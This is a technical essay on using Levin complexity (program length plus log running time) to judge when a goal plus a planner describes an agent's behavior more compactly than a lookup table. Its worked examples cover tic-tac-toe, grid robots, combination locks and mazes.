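# Levin complexity and goal attribution: when a short goal plus a search beats a lookup table

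## Program length, running time and descriptions of behavior

Goal attribution means explaining what a system does by naming something that it pursues. People explain one another this way, and also pets, thermostats and chess programs. The explanation is a kind of compression. "She wants to catch the train" replaces a long list of turns, stairs and pushed doors. Algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how short a description of an object can be, has tools for measuring how good such a compression is. One of them, Levin complexity, counts both the length of a description and the time a computer needs to unpack it. Both matter for goals, which are usually quick to state but slow to work out.

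Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) describes two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One computes its moves from the board and the rules using the minimax algorithm, while the other looks them up in a table that lists a move for every board. Both programs play the same moves in every game.

Minimax works backward from finished games. A finished game has the value 1 if the first player won, −1 if the first player lost and 0 if it was a draw. A position where the first player is to move gets the highest value among the positions one move later, and a position where the second player is to move gets the lowest. Repeating this back to the empty board gives every position a value and every unfinished position a best move. *Looking ahead* (Casselman, 2024) gives the routine in nine lines of pseudocode.

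Shah distinguishes the two players by changing the rules so that three in a row loses. Given the new rules, minimax still plays perfectly, while the table player loses to almost anyone. As a reader commented under the essay, some person or search had to fill in the table, but the goal behind that work need not be in the player itself. For Shah, attributing goals is useful because it predicts behavior in new circumstances. He admits, though, that one could say the table player has the goal of following its table, and that he has no theoretical way to rule out such goals.

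Leave the rules alone, then, and there is one behavior with two descriptions. Which is better?

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, here for every board. A *lookup table* is a program that stores the action for each situation and only reads it out. A *planner* is a program that takes a goal and an environment and returns a policy; minimax is one. A *goal-plus-planner description* is a program that consists of a goal and a planner and outputs the behavior being described. Because the two tic-tac-toe players have the same policy, comparing descriptions can show only whether the goal is a good way to describe what both of them do, not which player is which.

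### Goals as short descriptions

To compare descriptions by length, one needs a measure that does not reward clever notation. The standard choice is Kolmogorov complexity, K. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, as Hutter explains in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2007). The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. In tic-tac-toe, y would be the rules of the game.

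We can prove by counting that most objects have no short description. There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits but fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that short. A policy can also be written as a string, by listing the action for each situation in a fixed order.

The AI safety researcher Michele Campolo turned this into an argument about goals in 2020. A typical lookup table has a complexity close to the number of situations (times log₂ A, if there are A actions), because nothing much shorter reproduces it. By contrast, a learning algorithm can derive a policy from a reward function computed by a short procedure that reads data about the environment. In a maze, the procedure might give 1 for the exit and the same small penalty for every other square, so it only has to recognize the exit. The procedure and the learning algorithm together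 determine what to do on every square. They also work for a much larger maze, where the table would need a line for each new square. On this view, "it wants to get out" is a goal because it is a short description of many policies in many mazes.

Everything here depends on the length of the reward function. Every policy is optimal for some reward function if the rewards can be set separately for each square, but a reward function without any pattern takes as much space to write down as the table it was supposed to replace. This resolves the problem Shah left open, because "act according to this table" fails as a goal when stating it takes no less space than the table itself.

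A policy that always picks the same action has a very short description, but few people would call it goal-directed. Campolo accepted this when a reader raised it, and suggested that such an agent makes no effort to stay able to take its favorite action. So failing to shorten the description of a policy counts against attributing a goal to it, but shortening the description is not enough to justify the attribution.

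*Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) counts 5,478 distinct positions in tic-tac-toe. A choice among nine squares takes log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so a lookup table with one move per position takes about 17,400 bits. This is a slight overestimate, since finished games need no move. If rotations and reflections count as the same board, 765 positions remain, and the table takes about 2,400 bits plus some code for rotating and reflecting boards. If the goal and the planner together take m = 1,000 bits, a round figure for a few lines of code in a compact language, they are shorter than either table.

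The short goal plus a search has a smaller advantage over a table that has been optimized for size. Lomont used a constraint solver to search for the smallest table that never loses and found that 96 entries are enough. With 15 bits per entry to identify the board and 4 for the move, the table takes 1,824 bits. But it follows a different policy from the full table of minimax moves. It covers only the boards that its own moves can lead to, and when moving second against a random opponent it wins 85% of games, compared with 78% for the full table. Being free to choose among equally safe moves saves many bits, but an observer who has to describe a given player can't choose that player's moves.

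### Running time and Levin's Kt

K measures only the length of the shortest program and ignores how long that program runs, a gap that doesn't show in a game as small as tic-tac-toe. Minimax for chess is hardly longer than minimax for tic-tac-toe (the rules take more room), so perfect chess has a short description under K, although no existing machine could finish the computation. Fortnow, in *Kolmogorov Complexity and Computational Complexity*, remarks that this makes any complexity theorist cringe, since a small program is of little use if it needs the life of the universe to produce its output. As a comment on Campolo's post pointed out, K also counts only the training code of a chess network that took a year to train. Running time matters when someone attributes a goal to a system in order to predict its next move, because a goal is no use for prediction if nobody can compute its consequences.

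Levin complexity, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : U(p) = x in t steps }

Running for a thousand steps adds about 10 bits to a program's Kt, and running for a million adds about 20. A machine that had run a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have added about 88 bits by now, roughly the space of eleven letters of plain text. So the running time of Fortnow's universe-long program does raise its Kt, but only slightly.

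The measure came out of work on search problems. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) is famous as one of the founding papers on NP-completeness, the theory of problems to which all other problems with easily checkable answers reduce. Its second theorem, which got much less attention, states that every search problem with easily checkable answers has an algorithm that is optimal up to a constant factor and a modest additive term. The paper doesn't describe the algorithm or define Kt. Allender, Koucký and colleagues, in *The Pervasive Reach of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity in Computational Complexity Theory*, trace the earliest published definition of Kt to a 1984 paper by Levin.

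Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, recalls that he and his colleagues in Novosibirsk never learned of Levin's algorithm, and that one of them, Sazonov, published his own in 1980. Levin's algorithm tests candidate answers in order of increasing Kt, rather than increasing length as in the usual brute-force search. Levin later wrote in *Hardness of Search Problems* that his teacher Kolmogorov found the optimal algorithm "too abstract and straightforward to be publishable" and agreed to support the submission only if it included the results on universal problems, which made the paper famous.

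Changing the universal computer changes K by at most a constant, but it can change Kt by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the object's length, because one machine simulates another with some slowdown. Allender and colleagues regard this effect as mild, and it is, compared with the effect on KT, a measure that adds the running time itself rather than its logarithm. It is still large enough to make a difference of a few bits in Kt meaningless.

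### Why one bit trades against one doubling

Universal search, the algorithm behind Levin's second theorem, justifies the logarithm in Kt, which can otherwise look like an arbitrary way to add running time to program length.

Say that somebody wants an object that passes a certain test and has no idea how to produce it. Universal search tries every program, in phases. In phase i it takes each program p of at most i bits, runs it from the start for 2^(i−|p|) steps, tests whatever comes out, and stops at the first success. If nothing passes, phase i+1 begins. Every old program now gets twice the time, and the programs of i+1 bits get their first step. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, give the procedure as a short double loop. The budgets, in steps, look like this:

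| Phase | 3-bit program | 8-bit program | 10-bit program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 1 | none |
| 9 | 64 | 2 | none |
| 10 | 128 | 4 | 1 |
| 11 | 256 | 8 | 2 |

A 10-bit program that needs one step, an 8-bit program that needs 4 and a 3-bit program that needs 128 all finish in phase 10. Their scores under Kt are 10 + 0, 8 + 2 and 3 + 7. Adding one bit to a program's length halves the number of steps it gets in each phase, so it finishes one phase later. Doubling its running time also delays it by one phase.

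The programs form a prefix-free code, meaning that no program is the beginning of another, so by the Kraft inequality the numbers 2^(−|p|) add up to at most 1. Phase i therefore takes at most 2^i steps in total, and the phases up to and including i take fewer than 2^(i+1). A program with running time t finishes in the first phase that gives it a budget of at least t steps, which is phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. So the search ends within 4 · 2^|p| · t steps, not counting the tests. Chedid (2017) does the same count line by line in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* and gets 2^(|p|+1) · t for a program that exactly uses up its budget.

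Kt(x) is the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that print x within t steps, and Levin search finds x in a number of steps of order 2^Kt(x). Hutter therefore treats Kt as the logarithm of the search's running time and concludes that Kt is computable. Kolmogorov complexity K is not computable, because we can never rule out that some shorter program, still running, will eventually print x.

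If the object is a record of a system's behavior and the test compares a program's output with that record, universal search would find the lookup table and the goal-plus-planner description in order of their Kt values, apart from rounding to whole phases. This is a decent reason to add one bit per doubling of running time by default, but it concerns finding descriptions. Someone who already has the description and only needs to run it might want a different rate, and relatives of Kt such as Schmidhuber's speed prior do weigh time differently.

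### The same bound for problem solvers

Universal search can look for solutions to a task as well as for descriptions. Let A be any program that solves instance x of the task in time T_A(x), and let ℓ(A) be its length. Up to the cost of simulating one machine on another, the universal solver U satisfies

T_U(x) ≤ 2^ℓ(A) · T_A(x)

The logarithm of the right-hand side is ℓ(A) + log₂ T_A(x), the sum used to define Kt, evaluated here for A. The theorem is remarkable because the factor 2^ℓ(A) stays the same however hard the instance is. But the factor is so large that hardly anyone runs the algorithm as it stands. Schaul and Schmidhuber note that for a solver of only 50 bits, it is already about 10^15.

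*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) builds a theory of learning on this bound for tasks where a checker or reward signal is available. Brute force eventually solves any such task, so experience helps by speeding up the search, not by making the problem more solvable. Following an observation Ray Solomonoff made in the 1980s, the theory is that experience gives useful solvers shorter codes, and each bit saved halves the factor in the bound.

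To apply this to language models that reason step by step, they need a notion of time for a process that involves chance. They divide the length of a chain of reasoning by its probability. They illustrate this with a function that can be inverted only by trying all 2^n inputs of n bits. A machine that guesses k of the bits at random and searches through the rest has only 2^(n−k) candidates to try, but it guesses right with probability 2^(−k), so the ratio is 2^n for every k. Each guessed bit halves both the search time and the probability of success, so one bit trades against one doubling of time, as in Kt.

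Achille and Soatto also show that when time is not penalized, a system can reach optimal performance by brute force without learning anything from its data. K also ignores running time, so a planner counts as a short description of perfect chess however long it takes to run.

### Tic-tac-toe with time included

Lomont counts 549,946 nodes in the full tic-tac-toe game tree, where a position appears once for every order of moves that leads to it. One pass of minimax over the tree yields a move for every position. At 100 steps per node, the pass takes 55 million steps, which adds just under 26 bits and brings the goal-plus-planner description to about 1,026 bits. The lookup table takes at least one step for each of its 17,400 bits, which adds at least 14 bits to that length.

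The planner runs some 3,000 times as long as the table, which adds about 12 bits to its total. Slowing the planner by another factor of a million would add only 20 more bits, leaving its total still well below the table's. The result for this game depends more on the figure of 1,000 bits for the goal and minimax. In a clumsy programming language where they took 3,000 bits, the table of 765 positions could have the lower total.

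## Setting up a fair comparison

The tic-tac-toe totals depend on choices that were explained only briefly. Both programs had to give a move for every board, including boards that the player's own moves would never lead to. Running time was counted until the last move was printed, and the language was compact. Other choices would give the same two programs different totals, and someone who chooses after seeing the totals can often decide which program wins. So before counting any bits, we have to settle what the programs must print, what information they get without adding to their totals, which running time counts, and what machine they run on.

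### The object

Our example is a small robot on a grid of 25 squares. It can move in four directions, so the number of actions is A = 4. After each move, a sensor reports whether the robot bumped into something, so the number of possible observations is O = 2. The robot runs for T steps, where T is its *horizon*.

The smallest thing to describe is a *fixed plan*, a sequence of T actions that does not react to observations. An observer who has watched a single run has seen only that sequence, and in a known world without chance, the robot will never do anything else. But a plan leaves out what the robot would have done after an unexpected bump, and people mostly attribute goals to predict such responses.

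A policy over histories suits a system with memory because it gives an action for every sequence of observations the robot might have had so far. It doesn't need a separate record of the robot's past actions, since a deterministic policy and the observations determine them. But observers rarely see the whole policy. Over 20 steps it has more than a million entries, and one run visits 20 of them. To learn the others, an observer has to rerun the robot many times or read its code.

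A policy over states gives one action per state, however the robot got there. This suits mazes and most board games, and it keeps the policy small. But someone has to decide what counts as a state, and the system may not be able to tell its states apart. A robot with only a bump sensor often doesn't know which of the 25 squares it is on, so a policy over squares may describe behavior that no such robot could produce.

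Both programs must print the same object in the same order. It would be unfair to compare a planner that finds one 20-step plan with a lookup table that covers a million histories.

### Free information

Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, extend Kt to a conditional version, Kt(x|y), in which programs get some information y as input, as in K(x|y). The length of y doesn't count toward Kt, but the time a program spends reading and using it does. Fortnow also lists a second way to supply information, as an oracle that the program can query. If the information is a model of the environment, the planner has to run the simulation itself when the model is an input, but not when it is an oracle. If simulating one move takes a thousand steps and the simulation takes up most of the running time, an oracle that answers in one step lowers Kt by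 about 10 bits.

The model of the environment is the most important thing to leave out of the length count. A planner needs it to work out where actions lead, but a lookup table doesn't. If its length counted, the map of the maze would set a minimum on every planner's complexity, and a simple goal could lose to a lookup table merely because the environment is complicated. An observer trying to predict the robot usually has the map already, which is a good reason not to count it.

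However, a world model whose length isn't counted can already contain the goal. The rules of chess define a win, so if their length isn't counted, specifying the goal of winning adds almost nothing to the total. The same is true of a simulator that displays a score. A cautious rule is to exclude the description of how the world changes and what the sensors report, but to count any ranking of outcomes.

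The table should also be able to use any information that isn't counted in the description length. If the rules of tic-tac-toe are given, the table can omit finished games and number only the legal moves, so a board with two empty squares needs 1 bit instead of 3.17. The full table then shrinks from about 17,400 bits to about 7,800. The table that merges rotations and reflections shrinks from about 2,400 bits to about 1,090, plus the code for turning the boards, and that is hardly more than the 1,026 bits of the goal-plus-planner description. Minimax would get shorter too, if its 1,000 bits had included the rules. Even so, part of the goal's apparently large advantage came from an inefficient encoding of the table.

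It may seem simpler to price the world and the policy together and then subtract the price of the world. For K this works, thanks to a theorem known as symmetry of information:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a term of order log n for strings of n bits

*Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) credits Ronneburger with proving in 2004 that symmetry of information fails for Kt. This is less surprising given that Kt counts the logarithm of running time. Two computations of a million steps each add about 20 bits apiece when measured separately, but only about 21 bits in total when one program does both. The comparison therefore has to treat the world as given from the start, because subtracting its complexity afterward can give a different answer.

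### The clock

The time counted in Kt runs from the program's start until it has output the whole object. That suits a reader who wants the complete policy. Someone who only wants the robot's next move might prefer to count the time to answer one query, where the program takes a history and returns an action.

In Allender's measure KT, the program gets a position i and must produce the i-th symbol of the object within t steps, for every i. On a machine that can jump to any address, a lookup table does this very quickly. For the robot's policy over 10-step histories, printing the whole table takes at least 2,046 steps, while finding one entry takes about a dozen. A planner may save no time by producing only one entry, because minimax has to search the entire tic-tac-toe tree to choose the opening move.

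If a complexity measure adds the logarithm of running time, the way time is measured makes little difference. For the full tic-tac-toe table, counting the time to answer queries instead of the time to print everything saves about 10 bits out of thousands. KT adds the time itself, so the choice can matter a great deal.

A third option, used by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, is to separate computing in advance from acting. A chess program may train for months and then move within a second. If only the time during play counts, a planner can fill in a table beforehand and read from it during play, so the program is short and still answers fast. The goal-based description then beats the lookup table about as easily as under K. Counting only the time during play makes sense for someone buying the chess program, but less sense for someone judging a description, who has to do the months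 of computing before it yields a move.

### The machine

Every price in bits refers to some universal computer. Lu and Oliveira use machines that they call time-optimal. Whatever another machine M prints in t steps, a time-optimal machine can print with a program at most c bits longer, in at most c · t · log t steps, where c depends only on M. Moving a program from M to such a machine therefore raises its Kt price by at most

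c + log₂ c + log₂ log₂ t

The last term is tiny, less than 5 bits for the 55 million steps of minimax. It also causes the drift in Kt between machines. The drift is logarithmic because a program that runs for much more than 2^|x| steps has a higher total of length plus log time than one that just prints x, so log₂ log₂ t stays below roughly log₂ |x|.

The main problem is the constant c, which is roughly the length of an interpreter for one machine written for the other. It can be hundreds of bits even between very compact languages, and far more between everyday ones. A difference smaller than c can reverse on another machine, so the gap between 1,026 and 1,090 bits in tic-tac-toe is best treated as a tie.

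For a single behavior, the choice of universal computer can erase any difference in complexity between a goal and a lookup table. Suppose someone builds a computer on which the one-bit program 0 prints the complete policy of a particular robot, while 1 followed by any ordinary program runs that program. This computer is still universal, and every ordinary program is only one bit longer. But the robot's policy now has a one-bit description, and no goal can have a shorter one.

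Nobody would accept such a machine, but reasonable choices can cause a milder form of the same problem. An explanation like "it wants to get out" is in English, so whoever turns it into a program has to choose the basic operations. If measuring the distance between two squares is a basic operation, seeking the exit takes one line of code and following the left-hand wall takes several. If the basic operations are touching and turning, the wall-following program is shorter. Both sets of operations are reasonable, but which robot counts as simpler depends on which set is chosen.

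Choosing a general-purpose language before looking at the behavior helps, but only by preventing someone from picking a language that gives the answer they want. It helps more to look at how each description's total in bits grows with the horizon T. The constant for switching machines doesn't depend on T, so a difference that keeps growing with T will eventually exceed it on any ordinary pair of machines. A constant of 1,000 bits is about half the total for the robot's 10-step history table and less than a two-thousandth of the total for its 20-step table. If a choice remains open, such as how many bits to add for running time, one can leave that number as a variable and work out where the result of the comparison changes.

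### What the lookup table costs

With these choices made, the table is easy to price. It needs log₂ A bits per entry, so only the number of entries differs:

- A fixed plan has T entries and takes T log₂ A bits.
- A policy over observation histories has N entries and takes N log₂ A bits, where N = (O^T − 1)/(O − 1).
- A policy over S states takes S log₂ A bits.

The formula for N adds up the number of histories of each length. The first action comes before any observation, so there is one empty history. There are then O histories of one observation, O² of two, and so on up to O^(T−1). For three steps with the bump sensor, that makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 entries, and at 2 bits each the table takes 14 bits. If only one observation is possible, the sum is T and the policy is a fixed plan again.

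Under Kt the reading time comes on top. Printing a table of B bits takes at least B steps, so the total is at least B + log₂ B. For the robot, rounded to whole bits, the totals are:

| Behavior | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 9 | 24 | 45 |
| Policy over histories | 18 | 2,057 | 2,097,171 |
| Policy over 25 squares | 56 | 56 | 56 |

Each extra step adds about 2 bits to the Levin complexity of the plan, roughly doubles that of the history table and doesn't change that of the state table. Running time adds little to any of them. Even the largest table takes just over two million steps to print, which adds 21 bits.

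A few details can change these figures. The code that reads the table adds a constant, which stays small if both programs are given A, O and T as inputs and so don't have to mark where the table ends. If A is not a power of two, getting close to log₂ A bits per entry requires packing several actions together. With three actions, for example, five entries fit into 8 bits, which is 1.6 bits each, and the minimum is 1.585. A policy over states may also have to depend on the time left. A robot that must be back at its charger by the last step may act differently on the same square early and late, and then its table needs S · T entries. For 25 squares and 10 steps, that is 500 bits instead of 50.

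The formula for histories also assumes that any observation can follow any history. In a known maze, many sequences of bumps are impossible, and a table that uses the free map can omit them. N is then an upper bound, and the table may need far fewer entries.

### Two programs, no minimum

Kt(x|y) is a minimum over all programs that print x given y, so the length of any such program plus the logarithm of its running time is an upper bound on it. The lookup table gives one upper bound and the goal-plus-planner description gives another. We can compare these bounds by computing the two sums, without finding the program that achieves the minimum.

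The two outcomes aren't equally informative. If the goal-plus-planner description has a lower total of length plus log runtime than the table, the behavior's Levin complexity is certainly below the table's total, whatever other programs exist. If the table has the lower total, the result rules out only this goal with this planner, and a faster planner or a better-chosen goal might still beat the table. A program that involves no goal, such as a compressed table or a rule like "always turn left", could also beat both.

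Finding the true minimum is infeasible in practice. Lu and Oliveira note that brute force computes Kt in time exponential in the length of the string, and they give two reasons to expect that nothing much faster exists. The search seems to require going through all programs up to some length, and even checking whether one of them prints x can take exponentially many steps.

No one has turned this into a proof. In October 2026, Goldberg and colleagues still called it "a longstanding open problem" whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide if Kt(x) ≤ s, given x and s. The best direct result is much weaker. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that no deterministic algorithm solves the problem in linear time, and that on random-access machines even quadratic time is not enough. The gap between n² and exponential time is embarrassing, because a proof that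 the problem lies outside polynomial time wouldn't have to settle P versus NP. It would only give an example of a problem that can be solved in exponential time but not in polynomial time, and theorists have known since the 1960s that such problems exist.

It has been easier to prove that close variants of Kt are hard to compute. One of them, rKt, lets the program toss coins and requires it to print x with probability at least 2/3. Lu and Oliveira present a 2019 proof by Oliveira that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm can even distinguish strings of very low rKt from strings of nearly maximal rKt. They add that, by a later result, this hardness comes entirely from the time it takes to run candidate programs. If randomness can be removed from algorithms with little extra computation, as many theorists believe, the same hardness holds for Kt. Another variant, nKt, lets the program guess,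 as long as every run prints either x or a failure symbol and at least one run prints x. Goldberg and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for nKt.

Even a fast algorithm for Kt might not help much with goals. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) point out in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* that an efficient method for recognizing that data have a short description does not automatically give a method for finding one. An observer could learn that a robot's policy has a 900-bit description and still have no idea what the robot's goal is.

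## Pricing exhaustive search for a fixed plan under Kt

The simplest planner goes through all possible plans in a fixed order, simulates each one in the model of the world, and prints the first that reaches the goal. The code is short and works for any goal that a program can check, so it makes sense to evaluate this planner under Kt first.

Suppose that exactly one plan of T actions reaches the goal, and that the system carries out this plan. With A actions to choose from at each step, the costs under Kt add up like this:

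- There are A^T plans to try.
- Simulating one plan takes about T steps, one for each action.
- Trying all the plans therefore takes about A^T · T steps.
- The base-2 logarithm of this number is T log₂ A + log₂ T.
- With m bits for the goal and the planner, the goal-plus-planner description costs m + T log₂ A + log₂ T.
- The lookup table stores T log₂ A bits and takes about T steps to read out, so it costs T log₂ A + log₂ T.

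The terms that grow with T are the same in both totals. The goal loses by m bits, whether the plan has ten steps or ten million. For a robot with four moves and m = 1,000, the totals in bits are:

| Horizon T | Steps in the search | Lookup table | Goal plus search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^7 | 23 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 2 · 10^13 | 44 | 1,044 |
| 100 | 2 · 10^62 | 207 | 1,207 |
| 1,000 | 10^605 | 2,010 | 3,010 |

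Each step here handles a whole action instead of a single bit, so the table's totals are 1 bit lower than before. K ignores the number of steps, so under K the goal would take 1,000 bits at every horizon and be shorter than the table for plans of more than 500 moves.

The time for exhaustive search grows exponentially with T, so its logarithm grows in proportion to T, at the same rate as the table's size. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) puts the number of computational steps the universe has made since the Big Bang at 10^123, and the logarithm of that number is only about 400 bits. Trying every plan of 200 moves takes roughly that many steps, but a table of 200 moves also takes 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

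A search that tries numbered plans in order and stops at plan i has made i tries, which adds log₂ i bits to Kt. Writing down i also takes about log₂ i bits, and a program that contains i can produce the plan without searching.

Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence also uses logarithms of running times. Kosoy chose the logarithm because a brute-force search over n bits should be "roughly equivalent to hard-coding n bits". This equivalence holds only if each doubling of running time counts as one bit. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) describes a continuum of rates that includes this one.

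Levin gave a related justification. *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, the 1984 paper that defined Kt, uses natural logarithms. Converted to bits, its result is that an algorithm can list all objects with a Kt of n in about 2^n steps. Levin adds that, within a constant factor, Kt is a minimal function with this property.

Mixing storage and search doesn't lower Kt either. If a program stores the first 300 moves of a 600-move plan and searches for the rest, the stored half adds 600 bits of program length and the search adds 600 bits of log running time. In *The program is still there*, Silva (2026) proves a more general version for search methods whose only information about a candidate is its score. The result, which Silva calls a conservation law, is that each bit of structure built into a search removes at most one bit of search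 under certain conditions, for instance that only one program generates the target and only an exact match counts.

On average, a search finds the right plan halfway through, which lowers the goal's total by 1 bit. Plans with the same opening can share the simulation of that opening, which saves nearly 10 bits at T = 1,000. Neither saving makes up for m. But m depends on the machine, and a gap that never grows with T may never exceed the constant for switching machines. The gap also shrinks as a share of the goal's total, from 98% at T = 10 to 5% at T = 10,000. For long plans, it is therefore fairer to call the result a tie than a loss for the goal, although the goal cannot win with this planner.

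### When many plans reach the goal

So far, only one plan reached the goal. Most everyday goals are less demanding. If a share f of all plans reaches the goal and these plans are scattered through the search order, the planner needs about 1/f tries to find one. The goal-plus-planner description then costs

m + log₂(1/f) + log₂ T

Suppose one plan in a thousand gets the robot to its charger, and the robot's plan is the first such plan the search finds. The search takes about a thousand tries, which adds 10 bits. For a plan of 600 moves, the goal's total is 1,000 + 10 + 9 = 1,019 bits and the table's is 1,209. The goal has the lower total for plans of 505 moves or more.

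In general, the search saves the logarithm of the number of plans that reach the goal, so the goal beats the table if more than 2^m plans reach it. With m = 1,000 and four possible moves at each step, this can't happen for plans shorter than 500 steps, because there are fewer than 2^1,000 of them.

The scattering condition matters because alphabetical order changes the last move fastest. If a goal requires a particular opening, the search can try almost all of the A^T plans before reaching that opening, even if every plan that starts with it works. A scrambled order avoids this but needs a little more code.

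It matters even more that the robot's plan is the one the search finds first. If the robot follows an arbitrary successful plan instead, the program has to specify which one. In the example, 4^600 / 1,000 plans succeed, so this takes about 1,190 bits. The program could store the first 1,190 bits of the plan, so that only about one successful plan begins that way, and search for the last 10 bits. Its total is 1,000 + 1,190 + 10 + 9 = 2,209 bits, again 1,000 more than the table.

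Real systems can often reach the same goal in several ways. Wanting to catch a train explains why a woman ends up on the platform, but if several streets lead to the station, it doesn't explain why she took a particular one. If she always prefers the shady side, a short rule can settle the choice, and the length of that rule counts toward m. If her choices have no pattern, the goal doesn't shorten a description of her exact route.

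Universal search tries candidates in order of their Kt, so it finds a plan x in on the order of 2^Kt(x) steps. If the planner uses it, the length plus log time of the goal-plus-planner description is about m + Kt(x). This can be much less than the total for the lookup table if x has a regular pattern, such as turning left 600 times. But some program prints x directly with a total of only Kt(x), so the goal-plus-planner description is still about m bits worse than the best description of the plan.

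### A lock and a maze

A planner can beat every direct description of the plan only by exploiting something about the problem that blind search ignores. For example, a combination lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 codes. Trying them all adds 13.3 bits for the number of tries, which is the same number of bits needed to write the code down. If the lock gives no sign until the whole code is right, no method is faster than trying codes, and the Kt total for the goal of opening the lock is m bits higher than for the stored code.

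Cheap locks are easier because a wheel may click when it reaches the right digit. Silva works out how much such feedback helps for programs with k hidden fields, each with two possible values. If all 20 fields have to be right before the score changes, even the best method needs about 524,000 tries on average. If the score improves with each block of five correct fields, it needs 63, and if every field gives its own feedback, it needs 11. The formula is

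1 + (k/κ)(2^κ − 1)/2

where κ is the number of fields that must be right together.

With 1,100 two-way switches and feedback after every ten, the search takes about 56,000 tries, which adds 16 bits. Each try takes about 1,100 steps, which adds another 10 bits, so the goal has a Kt of 1,026 bits, compared with 1,110 for the stored setting. Without feedback, the goal's Kt would be about 2,109 bits.

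It is a theorem that nothing beats trying codes only if the planner can do nothing else. If the planner's model of the world is not counted toward Kt, that model may include a full blueprint of the lock. For one class of programs where Silva proves the exponential bound, a method that reads the target sequence instead of scoring candidates finds each hidden field with a few arithmetic operations.

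If the blueprint is an arbitrary logic circuit, finding the code is the problem called CircuitSAT. Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2024), in *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems*, write that nobody has made progress on beating brute force for CircuitSAT on circuits with more than 5n gates, where n is the number of input bits. Whether any problem with easily checkable answers requires brute force is an open question and one of the main motivations behind P versus NP. P versus NP was still unsolved at the end of November 2026, when Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, described what a solution could put at risk. So for a lock with a known blueprint, the tie depends on a widely held assumption.

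The planner doesn't have to be fast in any practical sense to break the tie. If it takes A^(cT) steps for some c below 1, the goal wins from a horizon of about

T = m / ((1 − c) log₂ A)

Searching forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two searches meet often reduces c to 1/2. With four possible moves at each step and m = 1,000, the goal then has a lower Kt than the lookup table for plans longer than about 1,000 moves, even though the search takes around 2^1000 steps at that length. With c = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 5,000 moves.

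In a maze, the planner can do far better with breadth-first search, which starts at the entrance and marks all cells one move away, then all unmarked cells two moves away, and so on until it reaches the exit. It then follows the marks back to find a shortest route. In a maze of a million cells, it visits each cell at most once and checks up to four neighbors, which takes about 4 million steps. That adds 22 bits and brings the total for the goal-plus-planner description to about 1,022 bits, assuming the 1,000 bits include the code for marking cells.

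The table needs 2 bits for each free choice among four moves, so the goal wins from about 510 free choices. (The table's own reading time lowers this by about five.) For a route with 2,000 free choices, the three descriptions compare as follows:

| Description | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Lookup table | 4,011 |
| Goal plus exhaustive search | 5,011 |
| Goal plus breadth-first search | 1,022 |

Breadth-first search takes far fewer steps because many plans lead to the same cell, and the best way to continue depends only on the cell. The planner can therefore keep just one of the plans that reach a cell in the same number of moves. With S cells, it needs about S · A steps, so running time adds only log₂ S + log₂ A bits. Even in a maze of a trillion cells, this adds only 42 bits, and the goal starts to win at about 521 free choices instead of 511. In the lock, every partial code is a different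 situation, so S is about as large as A^T, and the goal and the fixed plan tie again.

Counting 2 bits per choice favors the goal. A table that uses the free map can omit corridors, where the robot has no choice, and a shortest route never doubles back, so the robot has at most three options at each junction. At log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits per junction, the goal beats the table only with about 645 junctions or more.

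In an empty hall of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, a robot needs 1,998 moves to cross between opposite corners, and there are about 2^1992 shortest routes. A very short program can print the route that goes 999 squares right and then 999 down, without using a goal. For an arbitrary shortest route, a table takes about 1,992 bits, and adding the goal and planner lengthens the description by about 1,000 bits. The goal gives a shorter description in the maze because the walls determine most of the route, and the map that shows them is not counted in the length.

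### Search steps as a measure of difficulty

The sum of length and log time also appears in research on testing animals, people and machines. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2015) defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of steps needed to find a policy that performs well enough, including the steps spent trying and checking other policies. As in universal search, finding a policy of L bits that runs for S steps takes about 2^L · S steps, and the logarithm of this is L + log₂ S. The task's difficulty is the smallest such sum over all acceptable policies. The C-test, an earlier test that asks people to continue letter series, already used Kt to rate its questions, and *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) gives the link to Levin search as a reason for preferring Kt to K.

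For the lock, the only acceptable policy is the code itself, so the difficulty is T log₂ A + log₂ T, the same value as for the lookup table. Hernández-Orallo objects to calling this a number of bits, because it combines information with time, and gives the unit as the logarithm of computational steps. The objection is fair for the lock, because trying codes for 2^13 steps is quite different from being told 13 bits, even though Kt counts them equally.

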